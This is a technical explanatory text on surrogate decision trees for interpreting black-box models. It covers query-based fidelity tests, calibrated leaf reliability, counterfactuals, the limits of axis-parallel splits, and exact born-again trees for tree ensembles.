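If a tree is grown until every leaf is homogeneous on the sample, each leaf predicts the only class it contains, so the tree has 100% fidelity on the training inputs by construction. This shows only that the algorithm kept splitting, because the tree would fit random labels just as well. If coin flips determined the labels of 1,000 different inputs, the tree would match all 1,000 flips but agree with new flips only about half the time.

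### What new queries can rule out

Anyone who can query the model can test a leaf on inputs that played no part in building it. Suppose the model disagrees with the leaf on a share $p$ of the box. A random input from the box agrees with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent queries all agree with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.05$, the probability that every query agrees is 0.051 after 58 queries and 0.0485 after 59. So if 59 random queries all agree, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, that 5% or more of the box disagrees. Ruling out smaller shares takes many more queries.

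| Share of disagreement to rule out | Agreeing queries needed, 95% confidence | Agreeing queries needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

The confidence level applies to one leaf at a time. A leaf where the model disagrees on exactly 5% of the box still has a 4.85% chance of passing the 59-query test. Keeping the risk of any false pass across 20 leaves below 5% requires 117 agreeing queries in each leaf.

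The share $p$ also depends on how one draws the queries. It is a share of the box's volume if the queries are spread evenly over the box, and a share of the applicants in the box if they resemble real applicants. A bank usually cares about the share of applicants.

Even a long run of agreeing queries can miss a small pocket where the model gives another class. In a box with ten features, for example, the model might give another class only when all ten values lie in the upper half of their ranges. This pocket fills $1/1024$ of the box, so 59 queries drawn uniformly at random miss it 94% of the time. Less than 5% of the box still disagrees, but the leaf is mixed, and someone who searched for the pocket deliberately could find it.

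### TREPAN's stopping test

Craven and Shavlik built a test of this kind into TREPAN. For each new node, the algorithm estimates the proportion $p_c$ of inputs that belong to the most common class and calculates a confidence interval around it. It queries the network for more inputs until

$$P(p_c < 1 - \varepsilon) < \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of other classes, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong. Craven and Shavlik set both to 0.05, so TREPAN makes a node a leaf once there is more than 95% confidence that at least 95% of the node's inputs have the same class. By the calculation above, this takes 59 queries if all return the same class. A fixed-size sample with one query that returns a different class would need 93.

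The test is designed to allow some mixing. A node in which 2% of inputs belong to another class will usually pass after enough queries, even though the boundary crosses it. TREPAN's leaves also don't all have to pass the test, because when the tree reaches its size limit, the nodes still in the queue become leaves too. These may be heavily mixed, so a reader needs to know which leaves passed the test and which were left unsplit because of the size limit.

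### When a proof is possible

If a box contains finitely many inputs, one can query the model on all of them. In the robot problems, jackets come in four colours, so a leaf for red jackets covers 108 of the 432 possible robots, and 108 queries would show whether it is homogeneous. With continuous features, some inputs always remain untested, so proving that a leaf is homogeneous requires some knowledge of the model's internals.

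For a simple enough model, a short proof can show that the prediction is the same throughout a leaf. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment whenever a score, income minus twice the debt, exceeds 10, and a leaf covers incomes above 50 and debts up to 20. Within the leaf, the score is lowest when debt is 20 and income is close to 50, where it approaches $50 - 40 = 10$. It stays above 10 because every income in the leaf is above 50, so the model predicts repayment throughout the leaf.

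A neural network's output usually has no such obvious lowest corner, so the proof is harder. Craven and Shavlik mention that in 1995 Thrun had already described a way to verify that a rule is consistent with a network, though without a method for finding concise rules. For some kinds of model, an algorithm can prove that every leaf is homogeneous as it builds the tree.

### Growing to homogeneity or pruning

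It is reasonable to grow surrogate trees further than ordinary ones. People prune ordinary trees largely because the true labels are noisy. For example, two patients with the same measurements may have different diagnoses. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, its outputs have no such noise. When the model assigns 3% of the inputs in a leaf to another class, this is part of its behaviour, and further splits could describe it.

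However, the algorithm has to place those splits using a finite sample, and few inputs reach the deep nodes unless it queries the model more. The larger tree is also harder to read. In their paper on *REASONX*, a tool for reasoning about decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) fitted surrogates to a black box that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the maximum depth from three to five allowed up to 32 leaves instead of 8 but increased fidelity only from 92.1% to 94.8%.

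*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a comparison of surrogate methods, required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training observations, so a tree could have no more than ten leaves. This keeps the rules short, but the model's decision boundary can easily cross leaves this large.

A sensible compromise is to keep a split if it improves fidelity on inputs not used to grow the tree, and to report how mixed each remaining leaf is. Pruning decisions should depend on how often the model agrees with each leaf, as well as on the predicted classes. Merging two neighbouring leaves that both predict default changes no predictions, but if the model agrees with one leaf on 99% of inputs and with the other on 70%, the merger hides that one rule is much more reliable than the other.

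### Calibrated fidelity for each leaf

We can estimate a leaf's fidelity as the share of its training inputs that the original model assigns to the leaf's class. This estimate is 100% for every leaf that is homogeneous on the sample, even if the leaf has very few inputs.

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, measured how misleading such estimates are and developed a correction for two-class problems:

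1. Train a neural network on two-thirds of the training data and set the rest aside for calibration.
2. Fit a tree to the network's predictions, with at least five training inputs in each leaf.
3. Give each leaf a score, namely the share of its training inputs that the network assigned to class 1.
4. Run the calibration inputs through the tree and the network, and record each input's score and predicted class.
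5. Use these records to turn each score into an interval for the probability that the network predicts class 1.

The last step uses Venn-Abers prediction, which adds a new input to the calibration set twice, once as class 0 and once as class 1. Each time, it fits a step function in which the probability of class 1 never falls as the score rises. The two resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval.

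Suppose 40 calibration inputs have the same score as the new input, and the network assigned 38 of them to class 1. If no other scores affect the result, the interval runs from $38/41$ to $39/41$, or 0.93 to 0.95. With only four calibration inputs, all in class 1, the interval is wider, from $4/5$ to $5/5$, because there is less evidence.

Johansson and colleagues compared trees with and without this correction on 25 data sets.

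| Average over 25 data sets | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fidelity | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Estimated minus measured fidelity, in percentage points | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.064 | 0.018 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between estimated and measured fidelity across groups of inputs with similar estimates. Calibration reduced it on 22 of the 25 data sets. The uncalibrated trees did worst on a set of sonar signals, where their estimated fidelity was 19 percentage points too high.

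For every data set, the measured fidelity also lay inside the average calibrated interval. This supports the method overall but does not test each leaf's interval. The method uses only a leaf's score, so all leaves whose training inputs are entirely class 1 (a score of 1) receive the same interval, even if only some are truly homogeneous. To get a figure for one particular leaf, it is better to query that leaf directly.

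The intervals turn the leaves into rules with a stated reliability. In a case study, Johansson and colleagues trained a network on 12,665 molecules to predict whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. One leaf had a single condition. If logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat instead of water, is at most 1.2, the network predicts no inhibition. The rule's fidelity interval was 0.961 to 1.0, so a chemist could reasonably treat the rule as a description of the network and check whether it makes chemical sense. Another leaf had an interval of 0.451 to 0.656, and the researchers labelled it "indecisive". The network may predict well for molecules in that leaf, but the tree didn't capture a simple pattern in its predictions.

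Users can also set a minimum reliability and ignore all leaves below it. State and colleagues tried this with a depth-three surrogate for the income model. Requiring at least 80% confidence in a leaf gave rules for 81% of test cases, with an average precision of 96.4%. Requiring 95% raised the precision to 97.9% but left rules for only 70% of cases.

### Nearly pure leaves and the regions of a network

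Leaves can also describe parts of a model where something other than the predicted class stays the same. In *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, Seo, Lin and Li (2021) approximated a network with several linear models, each for a different group of inputs. They first grouped inputs that produced similar values inside the network, then merged groups whose linear models made similar predictions. The linear models make the prediction within each group easier to read, but they do not show which inputs belong to the group.

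The method grows a decision tree for each group to separate its members from all other inputs, splitting until every leaf is pure or contains only identical points. It then removes everything below any node in which the share of group members reaches a threshold $\psi$, and keeps the resulting leaves that are larger than a minimum size. The path to each of these leaves describes a region in which the group dominates.

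The method formed three groups on a 753-feature data set for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. With $\psi = 0.9$, it found one description for each group.

| Group | Training points in the group | Points covered by the description | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 442 | 381 | 4 |
| 2 | 133 | 75 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 9 | 2 |

Four conditions were enough to describe most of the largest group, but the description of the smallest group covered few points. Since the threshold was 0.9, up to a tenth of the points in each leaf could belong to other groups.

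The labels in these leaves record which group an input belongs to rather than its predicted class, so the leaves are not homogeneous in the sense used for surrogate trees. Two inputs in group 1 can have different predicted classes, as can two inputs in group 2. Group 3 comes closest to a homogeneous leaf because its linear model is a constant that classifies every input as healthy.

Requiring complete purity can produce small leaves with many conditions. When Seo and colleagues set $\psi = 1$ on data from skin-cancer patients, the largest leaf for a group of 59 patients covered only 11 of them and needed seven conditions. Even if those 11 had been a fresh random sample, their agreement could have ruled out only a share of patients from outside the group of about 24% or more. For California house prices, the method found no concise descriptions. One example combined an upper limit on income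 with excluded ranges for six other variables.

### Choosing where to split or query next

Mixed leaves show where a surrogate needs more work. If homogeneous leaves cover 85% of the inputs, any part of the boundary that the tree has missed must lie in the mixed leaves that cover the other 15%. Further queries are most useful there, or near edges between leaves with different classes, where they can correct a threshold. TREPAN similarly ranks nodes by reach and fidelity, giving a node without disagreements a score of zero.

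If further splits would make the tree too large, the original model can make the predictions in the mixed regions. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example with a single feature, a tree of depth two and a black box that is always right. As the black box makes more of the predictions, it replaces the tree's leaves one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest error rate, so the remaining leaves are those whose rules hold most reliably.

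*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes storing rules about a model as axis-parallel boxes that need not fill the input space. A new input that fits none of the boxes triggers an update, so the set of rules can grow as inputs arrive. In an ordinary tree, every input falls into some leaf, so gaps in what is known about the model are visible only if the leaves carry reliability estimates.

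### Counterfactuals from other leaves

A counterfactual states how an input would have to change for the model to give it a different class. A surrogate tree makes such changes easy to find, because the path to each leaf with another class gives the conditions an input must meet to reach it.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses this in a method called LORE. To explain the model's decision on one input, LORE generates artificial inputs near it, aiming for equal numbers with the same class and with the other class, and fits a local surrogate tree to them. The path to the input's own leaf gives the reason for the decision. Of the leaves with the other class, LORE keeps those whose paths have the fewest conditions that the input fails.

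In their example, a tree denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, following the path "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Four other leaves would grant the loan.

| Leaf that grants the loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | Income |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | Job |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | Age, job |
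| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | Age, income |

LORE keeps the first two leaves because each requires only one change. It also builds a specific counterfactual input by moving the value that fails the condition just past the threshold, for example to an income slightly above 900.

This change always alters the tree's prediction, but it may not alter the black box's. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets with three types of black box. The local tree and the black box agreed on 96% of the inputs to be explained but on only 59% of the counterfactual inputs. With the other methods they tried for generating nearby inputs, agreement on the counterfactual inputs was only 35% to 50%. A likely reason is that a counterfactual input lies just past one of the tree's thresholds, so a small error in that threshold can leave it on the wrong side of the model's boundary.

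REASONX measures how far the feature values have to move instead of counting failed conditions. Users can add constraints, for example that a person's age may not fall, and the tool finds the closest point that satisfies them in each suitable leaf. These constraints may restrict the answer to a small part of a leaf. If the leaf is homogeneous on the sample, so is every part of it that contains sampled inputs. If the leaf is mixed, the remaining part may lie mostly on the wrong side of the boundary, so State and colleagues estimate the fidelity of that part again.

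To check a rule, REASONX by default samples 10,000 points evenly from the region and queries the black box. In one example with the income data, the black box agreed with the rule on 99.82% of the sampled points. This strongly supports the rule, but the roughly 18 disagreements prove that the black box assigns both classes within the region. Sampling evenly also ignores relationships between features, so the agreement rate may differ for real people. If the proposed counterfactual is a single input, one query is enough to check whether the model gives it the other class.

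## Why do axis-parallel splits limit fidelity?

Where the original model's decision boundary is slanted, it cuts through some of the boxes that form a univariate tree's leaves, so those leaves contain inputs of both classes however carefully one chooses the splits. Adding leaves makes the boxes along the boundary smaller but never removes them all. *HHCART* (Wickramarachchi, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) warns that a tree with axis-parallel splits can therefore end up with a complicated boundary where the true one is simple.

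### A diagonal boundary

Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit square, and the model predicts class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ and class 0 otherwise. The boundary is the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. A single oblique split, $x_1 - x_2 > 0$, reproduces it exactly with two leaves.

Where the diagonal passes through a leaf of a univariate tree, let $w$ be the width along $x_1$ of the segment inside the leaf. The leaf's box contains a square of side $w$ whose diagonal is this segment. The segment splits the square into two triangles of area $w^2/2$, one in each class. The leaf makes one prediction for its whole box, so it misclassifies at least one triangle.

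The leaves cover the diagonal from end to end, so the widths of the stretches add up to 1. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal. If the diagonal passes through $k$ of the tree's $L$ leaves, the error is therefore at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{w_i^2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2L}.$$

A staircase with equal steps reaches this bound. With four leaves, it looks like this:

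- $x_1$ at most 0.25: class 0.
- $x_1$ above 0.25:
  - $x_2$ at most 0.5: class 1.
  - $x_2$ above 0.5:
    - $x_1$ at most 0.75: class 0.
    - $x_1$ above 0.75: class 1.

Each leaf contains a quarter of the diagonal and misclassifies one triangle of area 1/32, so the error is 4/32 and the fidelity is 87.5%. Larger staircases with $L$ leaves follow the same pattern, with thresholds at $1/L$, $2/L$ and so on, alternating between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Reaching 99% fidelity takes 50 leaves, and 99.9% takes 500.

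The individual rules can stay short. A tree can test the thresholds in any order, so if it tests the middle ones first, it can reach any of 50 leaves within six tests. But a reader would have to combine all 50 rules to recognize a boundary that one inequality describes. The thresholds can also mislead readers. The four-leaf tree changes its prediction at $x_1 = 0.25$, but this value has no special role in the model, and a five-leaf tree would use 0.2 instead.

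### Boundaries at other angles

A leaf that contains a straight stretch of boundary $w$ wide and $h$ high misclassifies an area of at least $wh/2$. This minimum is small when the boundary is nearly parallel to an axis. For example, if the model predicts class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds $0.45 + 0.1x_2$, a single split of $x_1$ at 0.5 gives 97.5% fidelity, and ten leaves can give 99.5%. When the boundary is the diagonal, ten leaves give at most 95%.

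Changing a feature's units does not change the tree's fidelity. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes the boundary's slope, but the tree's thresholds scale by the same factor, so the tree makes the same errors. A univariate split can match a slanted boundary only if it uses a new feature that combines the old ones, such as income minus debt.

Many models may have boundaries that are nearly axis-parallel. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, argues that axis-parallel splits suit much tabular data because single features often have direct, independent relationships with the outcome. For example, if a customer who already has a loan is always refused another, a good model will learn something close to a threshold on that one feature. Slanted boundaries are more likely where the outcome depends on a comparison between features, such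 as whether income is large relative to debt.

### How the cost grows with the number of features

With more features, the boundary becomes a surface, and a tree needs many more boxes to follow it. With $d$ features, a grid of cells of side $1/m$ divides the input space into $m^d$ cells, and an ordinary boundary passes through roughly $m^{d-1}$ of them. In a cube, for example, a flat boundary passes through about $m^2$ of the $m^3$ cells. Halving the cell width therefore multiplies the number of boundary cells by about $2^{d-1}$ and divides each cell's volume by $2^d$, so the error only halves.

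Scott and Nowak (2004), in *Minimax-Optimal Classification with Dyadic Decision Trees*, made this argument precise. A dyadic decision tree is a univariate tree that always splits a box at its midpoint. They consider all boundaries that pass through at most $c\,m^{d-1}$ cells, for some constant $c$ and every $m$ that is a power of two, including boundaries that bend or consist of several pieces. For each such boundary, they prove that some dyadic tree with cells no narrower than $1/m$ misclassifies a volume of at most $c/m$. The tree uses small boxes along the boundary and large ones elsewhere, so some branches are much deeper than others.

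Even with freely placed thresholds, a tree can't improve on this rate if the boundary is flat and slants against every feature. A leaf's box can contain a large piece of such a boundary only if it is long in every direction, and then it also contains a large volume on each side. The leaf assigns one label to the whole box, so it mislabels one of those sides. Summed over $L$ leaves, the error is at least proportional to $L^{-1/(d-1)}$. With two features, this is the staircase's $1/L$ rate.

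| Features that matter | Increase in leaves to halve the error | Increase in leaves to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 5 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 10 | 512 times | 1,000,000,000 times |

The number of features in the table includes only those that affect the model's predictions. If a model has 20 inputs but ignores 17 of them, the tree doesn't need to split on those 17, so the row for three features applies. Scott and Nowak show that their method learns at the corresponding faster rate even when the relevant features aren't specified in advance. It also learns faster when the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, as happens when a few features nearly determine the rest.

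Different features may matter in different regions. A bank's model might use three features for homeowners and three others for tenants. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, prove error bounds for such cases. The bounds depend on the largest number of features that matter within any one region, which here is three instead of six. They assume that the tree can separate the regions with axis-parallel splits.

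### When few inputs lie near the boundary

A staircase's errors all lie close to the boundary, so they reduce fidelity only if inputs occur there. For the diagonal boundary $x_1 = x_2$, a staircase with steps of width $w$ is wrong only at points where $|x_1 - x_2| < w$. If no inputs fall where $|x_1 - x_2| < g$, and $w$ is at most $g$, the tree agrees with the model on every input that occurs.

Reaching 100% fidelity takes about $1/g$ leaves. With fewer, at least one leaf would contain a stretch of the diagonal wider than $g$, and inputs outside the gap in two opposite corners of that leaf would belong to different classes. For $g = 0.02$, where the gap covers about 4% of the square, 50 leaves give 100% fidelity, compared with 99% without the gap.

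A gap can arise around the boundary when the inputs form separate clusters and the boundary passes between them. The region near the boundary doesn't have to be empty to reduce the error. If inputs are a tenth as common there as under a uniform distribution, the error of a fine staircase of splits also falls to about a tenth, and a tree with 50 leaves reaches about 99.9% fidelity.

The tree and the model still disagree inside the gap, so they are not functionally equivalent. This matters if someone later uses the tree on inputs that used to be rare. It also matters for counterfactuals, which may fall into the gap even if no real input does.

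### A test with points close to the boundary

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, tested the opposite situation, in which all inputs lie near a curved boundary. Both features range from 0 to about 2.45, and a point belongs to class 1 if $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is at least 5, so the boundary is a quarter circle. They kept only points for which the sum of squares lies between 4 and 6, a narrow band around the boundary that covers 26% of the square.

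They generated ten data sets of 5,000 such points and used 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. After shuffling each training set in ten different ways, they had 100 neural networks, each with two hidden layers of five units. They then described every network with three kinds of tree:

- C5, the successor of C4.5, which grows an ordinary univariate tree;
- Extended C-Net, which grows a multivariate tree with the help of the network's weights;
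- EC-DT, which converts the whole network into a multivariate tree that agrees with it exactly.

The C5 trees averaged 38.7 leaves and 97.5% fidelity, the Extended C-Net trees averaged 11.1 leaves and 98.6% fidelity, and the exact trees averaged 13.4 leaves. The difference in size between the C5 and Extended C-Net trees is statistically significant. The difference in their average fidelity means little because fidelity varied so much between networks, with standard deviations of 9 and 10 percentage points.

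The C5 result is roughly the best the geometry allows. With the best choice of steps, the errors $wh/2$ along the quarter circle add up to about $1.14/L$ on points from the band. For $L = 39$ leaves, this is 2.9%, which limits fidelity to about 97.1%. The measured average can be slightly higher because the networks had learned only an approximate circle, with an average accuracy of 93.8%. On points spread evenly over the whole square, the same staircase would reach about 99.2% fidelity, because most points would be far from the boundary.

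### Univariate and multivariate surrogates compared

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning benchmarks, and on networks trained by trial and error to steer a simulated sheepdog. The sheepdog either collects stray sheep or drives the flock to a target. These networks have four inputs and choose one of four directions. The exact EC-DT trees have 100% fidelity in every case, so the table gives only their size. All figures are averages over 100 trees.

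| Data set | Fidelity, C5 | Fidelity, Extended C-Net | Leaves, C5 | Leaves, Extended C-Net | Leaves, EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 97.47% | 98.63% | 38.7 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Skin colour | 91.86% | 92.62% | 48.3 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Banknotes | 98.88% | 99.80% | 12.1 | 3.9 | 45.7 |
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 99.96% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Breast cancer | 96.49% | 96.67% | 8.9 | 3.1 | 11.4 |
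| Climate simulations | 94.04% | 94.17% | 6.9 | 2.9 | 17.0 |
| Ionosphere radar | 95.86% | 93.29% | 7.6 | 2.9 | 28.0 |
| Balance scale | 84.64% | 97.52% | 19.0 | 9.2 | 20.4 |
| Thyroid disease | 94.44% | 96.53% | 4.7 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Wine | 94.50% | 98.17% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 27.4 |
| Wall-following robot, 2 inputs | 97.84% | 98.40% | 9.9 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Wall-following robot, 4 inputs | 99.63% | 99.57% | 11.4 | 21.7 | 16.5 |
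| Wi-Fi location | 98.75% | 99.37% | 14.0 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| Skin disease | 99.39% | 98.51% | 8.1 | 6.3 | 28.0 |
| Satellite images | 96.83% | 98.86% | 70.8 | 38.6 | 80.9 |
| Image segments | 99.79% | 98.96% | 24.2 | 23.6 | 37.9 |
| E. coli proteins | 94.22% | 93.13% | 10.7 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 84.89% | 86.84% | 86.4 | 43.1 | 109.9 |
| Sheepdog, collecting | 94.16% | 99.45% | 791 | 137 | 232 |
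| Sheepdog, driving | 92.67% | 98.34% | 1,098 | 347 | 282 |

Extended C-Net uses C5 to grow its tree, but on values computed inside the network instead of the original features. Because the greedy algorithm is the same, differences in fidelity between C5 and Extended C-Net mainly reflect the kind of split available to each.

Restricting the tree to axis-parallel splits made little difference on most of the UCI data sets. Extended C-Net had higher fidelity than C5 on 12 of the 17 and lower fidelity on the other five, but its median advantage over all 17 was only about half a percentage point. For room occupancy, C5 reached almost perfect fidelity with only two or three leaves, so the network's boundary must have been close to a single threshold wherever there were inputs.

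The balance-scale data are the clearest exception, with a difference of 13 percentage points. Each input gives the weight on each side of a scale and its distance from the centre, and the task is to predict which way the scale tips. It tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger, so the prediction requires a comparison much like $x_1 > x_2$, which a threshold on a single weight or distance cannot express.

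Even a large univariate tree may not match a network closely, as the sheepdog networks show. The C5 trees for collecting had almost 800 leaves and disagreed with the network in 5.8% of situations, while multivariate trees with 137 leaves disagreed in 0.6%. If the C5 trees' error falls at the rate for four features, halving it would take eight times as many leaves, or more than 6,000.

In other cases, univariate splits mainly make the tree larger. For skin colour, the C5 trees had six times as many leaves as the Extended C-Net trees but nearly the same fidelity.

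The multivariate trees describe the network much better than the C5 trees do, but counting leaves understates their complexity. A C5 rule for skin colour has three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. An Extended C-Net rule for the same class has six, each on a weighted sum of all three colours. For the balance scale, the C5 trees had about 19 rules with 2.9 conditions each, or roughly 54 thresholds. The Extended C-Net trees had about 9 rules with 7.3 conditions each, or roughly 67 inequalities.

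Nguyen and colleagues recommend C5 for problems in which the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a straight line or flat surface divides them. They base this on plots of four data sets, where the classes looked easier to separate for room occupancy and the four-input robot than for skin colour and the balance scale. But the diagonal is a counterexample, because a univariate tree needs 50 leaves to reach 99% fidelity even though a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Linear separability matters less than whether the boundary follows the axes and how many inputs lie close to it.

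### Other causes of low fidelity

A surrogate tree can also have low fidelity because the algorithm chose poor splits or had too few queries to place them well. To separate these causes from the limit set by axis-parallel splits, let $E_L$ be the smallest disagreement with the model that any univariate tree with $L$ leaves can achieve. For the diagonal, $E_L = 1/(2L)$. More queries or a better algorithm can reduce an $L$-leaf tree's disagreement with the model, but not below $E_L$.

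Greedy splitting adds little error on the diagonal. With exact areas, the greedy algorithm first splits $x_1$ at 0.5, which is the best choice for two leaves. It then splits the two halves on $x_2$ at about 0.317 and 0.683, because the best thresholds for fidelity, 0.25 and 0.75, give a lower Gini gain. The resulting tree has 86.6% fidelity, compared with 87.5% for the best tree with four leaves. Of its 13.4% error, 12.5 points come from the axis-parallel splits and only 0.9 from the greedy search. On the chessboard, a tree with four leaves is exact, so all of the error comes from the search.

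Xu and colleagues study trees that minimize the error on the sample over all possible trees of a given size, which removes the effect of greedy search. They prove that, up to constant factors, the remaining error is at most $E_L$ plus a term for the limited sample. For noise-free labels, such as a surrogate's usually are, this term is nearly proportional to

$$\frac{L \log(nd)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled inputs and $d$ the number of features. Doubling the queries roughly halves this term, whereas doubling the leaves lowers $E_L$ but roughly doubles the term. A slanted boundary therefore makes a shortage of queries worse, because the tree needs many leaves.

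Scott and Nowak also show that no method learning from $n$ random samples with $d$ features can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/d}$ over the whole class of boundaries they consider. At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many samples with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. This bound also applies to oblique trees and neural networks, so it is separate from the limit on axis-parallel splits. A surrogate algorithm that chooses its own queries may do better.

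Some practical checks can help identify why a tree has low fidelity. If adding queries while keeping the number of leaves fixed raises fidelity on new inputs, the tree was trained on too few queries. If searching for splits more thoroughly, with the same queries and number of leaves, raises fidelity, the greedy algorithm was limiting it. Marton's method, for instance, adjusts all splits of an axis-parallel tree together instead of choosing them one by one. If neither change helps and fidelity rises only slowly as the tree grows, axis-parallel splits are the likely cause.

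One can also allow oblique splits and see whether a tree of the same size improves. An improvement is good evidence that axis-parallel splits were the problem, but a failure to improve proves little, because good oblique splits are hard to find. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2023) reports that an exhaustive search at a node with $n$ inputs and $p$ features takes at most $np$ evaluations for univariate splits but up to $2^p\binom{n}{p}$ for oblique ones. For 100 inputs and five features, that is 500 against 2.4 billion. Algorithms for oblique trees therefore rely on shortcuts and may miss a split that would have matched the boundary.

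## When can the limit be lifted?

A univariate tree can agree with a model on every input if the model's decision boundary consists of finitely many axis-parallel pieces. Random forests and boosted trees have such boundaries because they combine univariate trees. For a model with slanted or curved boundaries, one can train the model differently, so that a small tree can follow it, or give the tree richer tests.

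### Why one tree can replace a forest

Suppose three trees with one split each vote on points in the unit square:

- Tree A votes for class 1 if $x_1$ is above 0.2.
- Tree B votes for class 1 if $x_1$ is above 0.6.
- Tree C votes for class 1 if $x_2$ is above 0.3.

The forest predicts the class with the most votes. Its three thresholds divide the square into six cells, and each tree's vote is constant within a cell.

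| | $x_1$ up to 0.2 | $x_1$ from 0.2 to 0.6 | $x_1$ above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ above 0.3 | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |
| $x_2$ up to 0.3 | class 0 | class 0 | class 1 |

The forest's prediction is therefore constant in each cell, and a univariate tree that keeps splitting at these thresholds will eventually have only homogeneous leaves. Boosted trees add up scores instead of counting votes, but the total score is also constant in each cell. In both cases, the finished tree makes the same prediction as the original model for every input.

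However, with $h_j$ different thresholds on feature $j$, the grid has $\prod_j (h_j + 1)$ cells. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells. A readable equivalent tree is then possible only if each leaf can cover many cells.

### Born-again tree ensembles

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent tree, which must agree with the model on every possible input, including those that never occur. Breiman and Shang's older born-again trees only had to represent a model as well as possible under a given distribution of inputs, as *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) explains.

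Their algorithm is a dynamic program, which solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. The smaller problems here are regions, meaning boxes made of whole cells. Let $\Phi(R)$ be the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest throughout region $R$. If every cell in $R$ has the same class, a single leaf is enough and $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise,

$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{s} \max\{\Phi(R_s^-),\, \Phi(R_s^+)\},$$

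where $s$ runs over the thresholds that cross $R$, and $R_s^-$ and $R_s^+$ are the parts of $R$ below and above the threshold.

In the example, splitting $x_1$ first at either threshold leaves a part that needs two more levels, so the tree has a depth of three. Splitting $x_2$ at 0.3 leaves two rows that need only one more split each. The shallowest tree therefore has a depth of two:

- $x_2$ at most 0.3:
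  - $x_1$ at most 0.6: class 0.
  - $x_1$ above 0.6: class 1.
- $x_2$ above 0.3:
  - $x_1$ at most 0.2: class 0.
  - $x_1$ above 0.2: class 1.

This example has only 18 regions, but ten features with nine thresholds each give about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. Vidal and colleagues use two properties to avoid visiting most of them. First, a region needs a tree at least as deep as any of its parts does, which gives bounds that rule out many splits early. Second, raising a threshold enlarges the lower part and shrinks the upper one. If the lower part needs the deeper tree, raising the threshold can't reduce the depth, so the algorithm can find the best threshold by binary search.

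These shortcuts do not make every case manageable. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest equivalent tree, by depth or by number of leaves, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard. By contrast, Vidal and Ferry note that comparing two single trees takes only polynomial time because one can go through their leaves. In a forest of ten trees with eight leaves each, an input could reach any of up to $8^{10}$ combinations of leaves, or about a billion.

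### How large are the equivalent trees?

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, after reducing every continuous feature to ten levels. The table gives average leaf counts. The last column shows the counts after pruning, which removes every split that has no training inputs on one side.

| Data set | Whole forest | Shallowest equivalent tree | Equivalent tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
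|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Wheat seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |

On the pulsar data, a tree with 12 leaves reproduces the forest exactly and is small enough for anyone to read. On the breast cancer data, the smallest tree that reproduces the forest exactly has 890 leaves, too many for anyone to understand as a whole.

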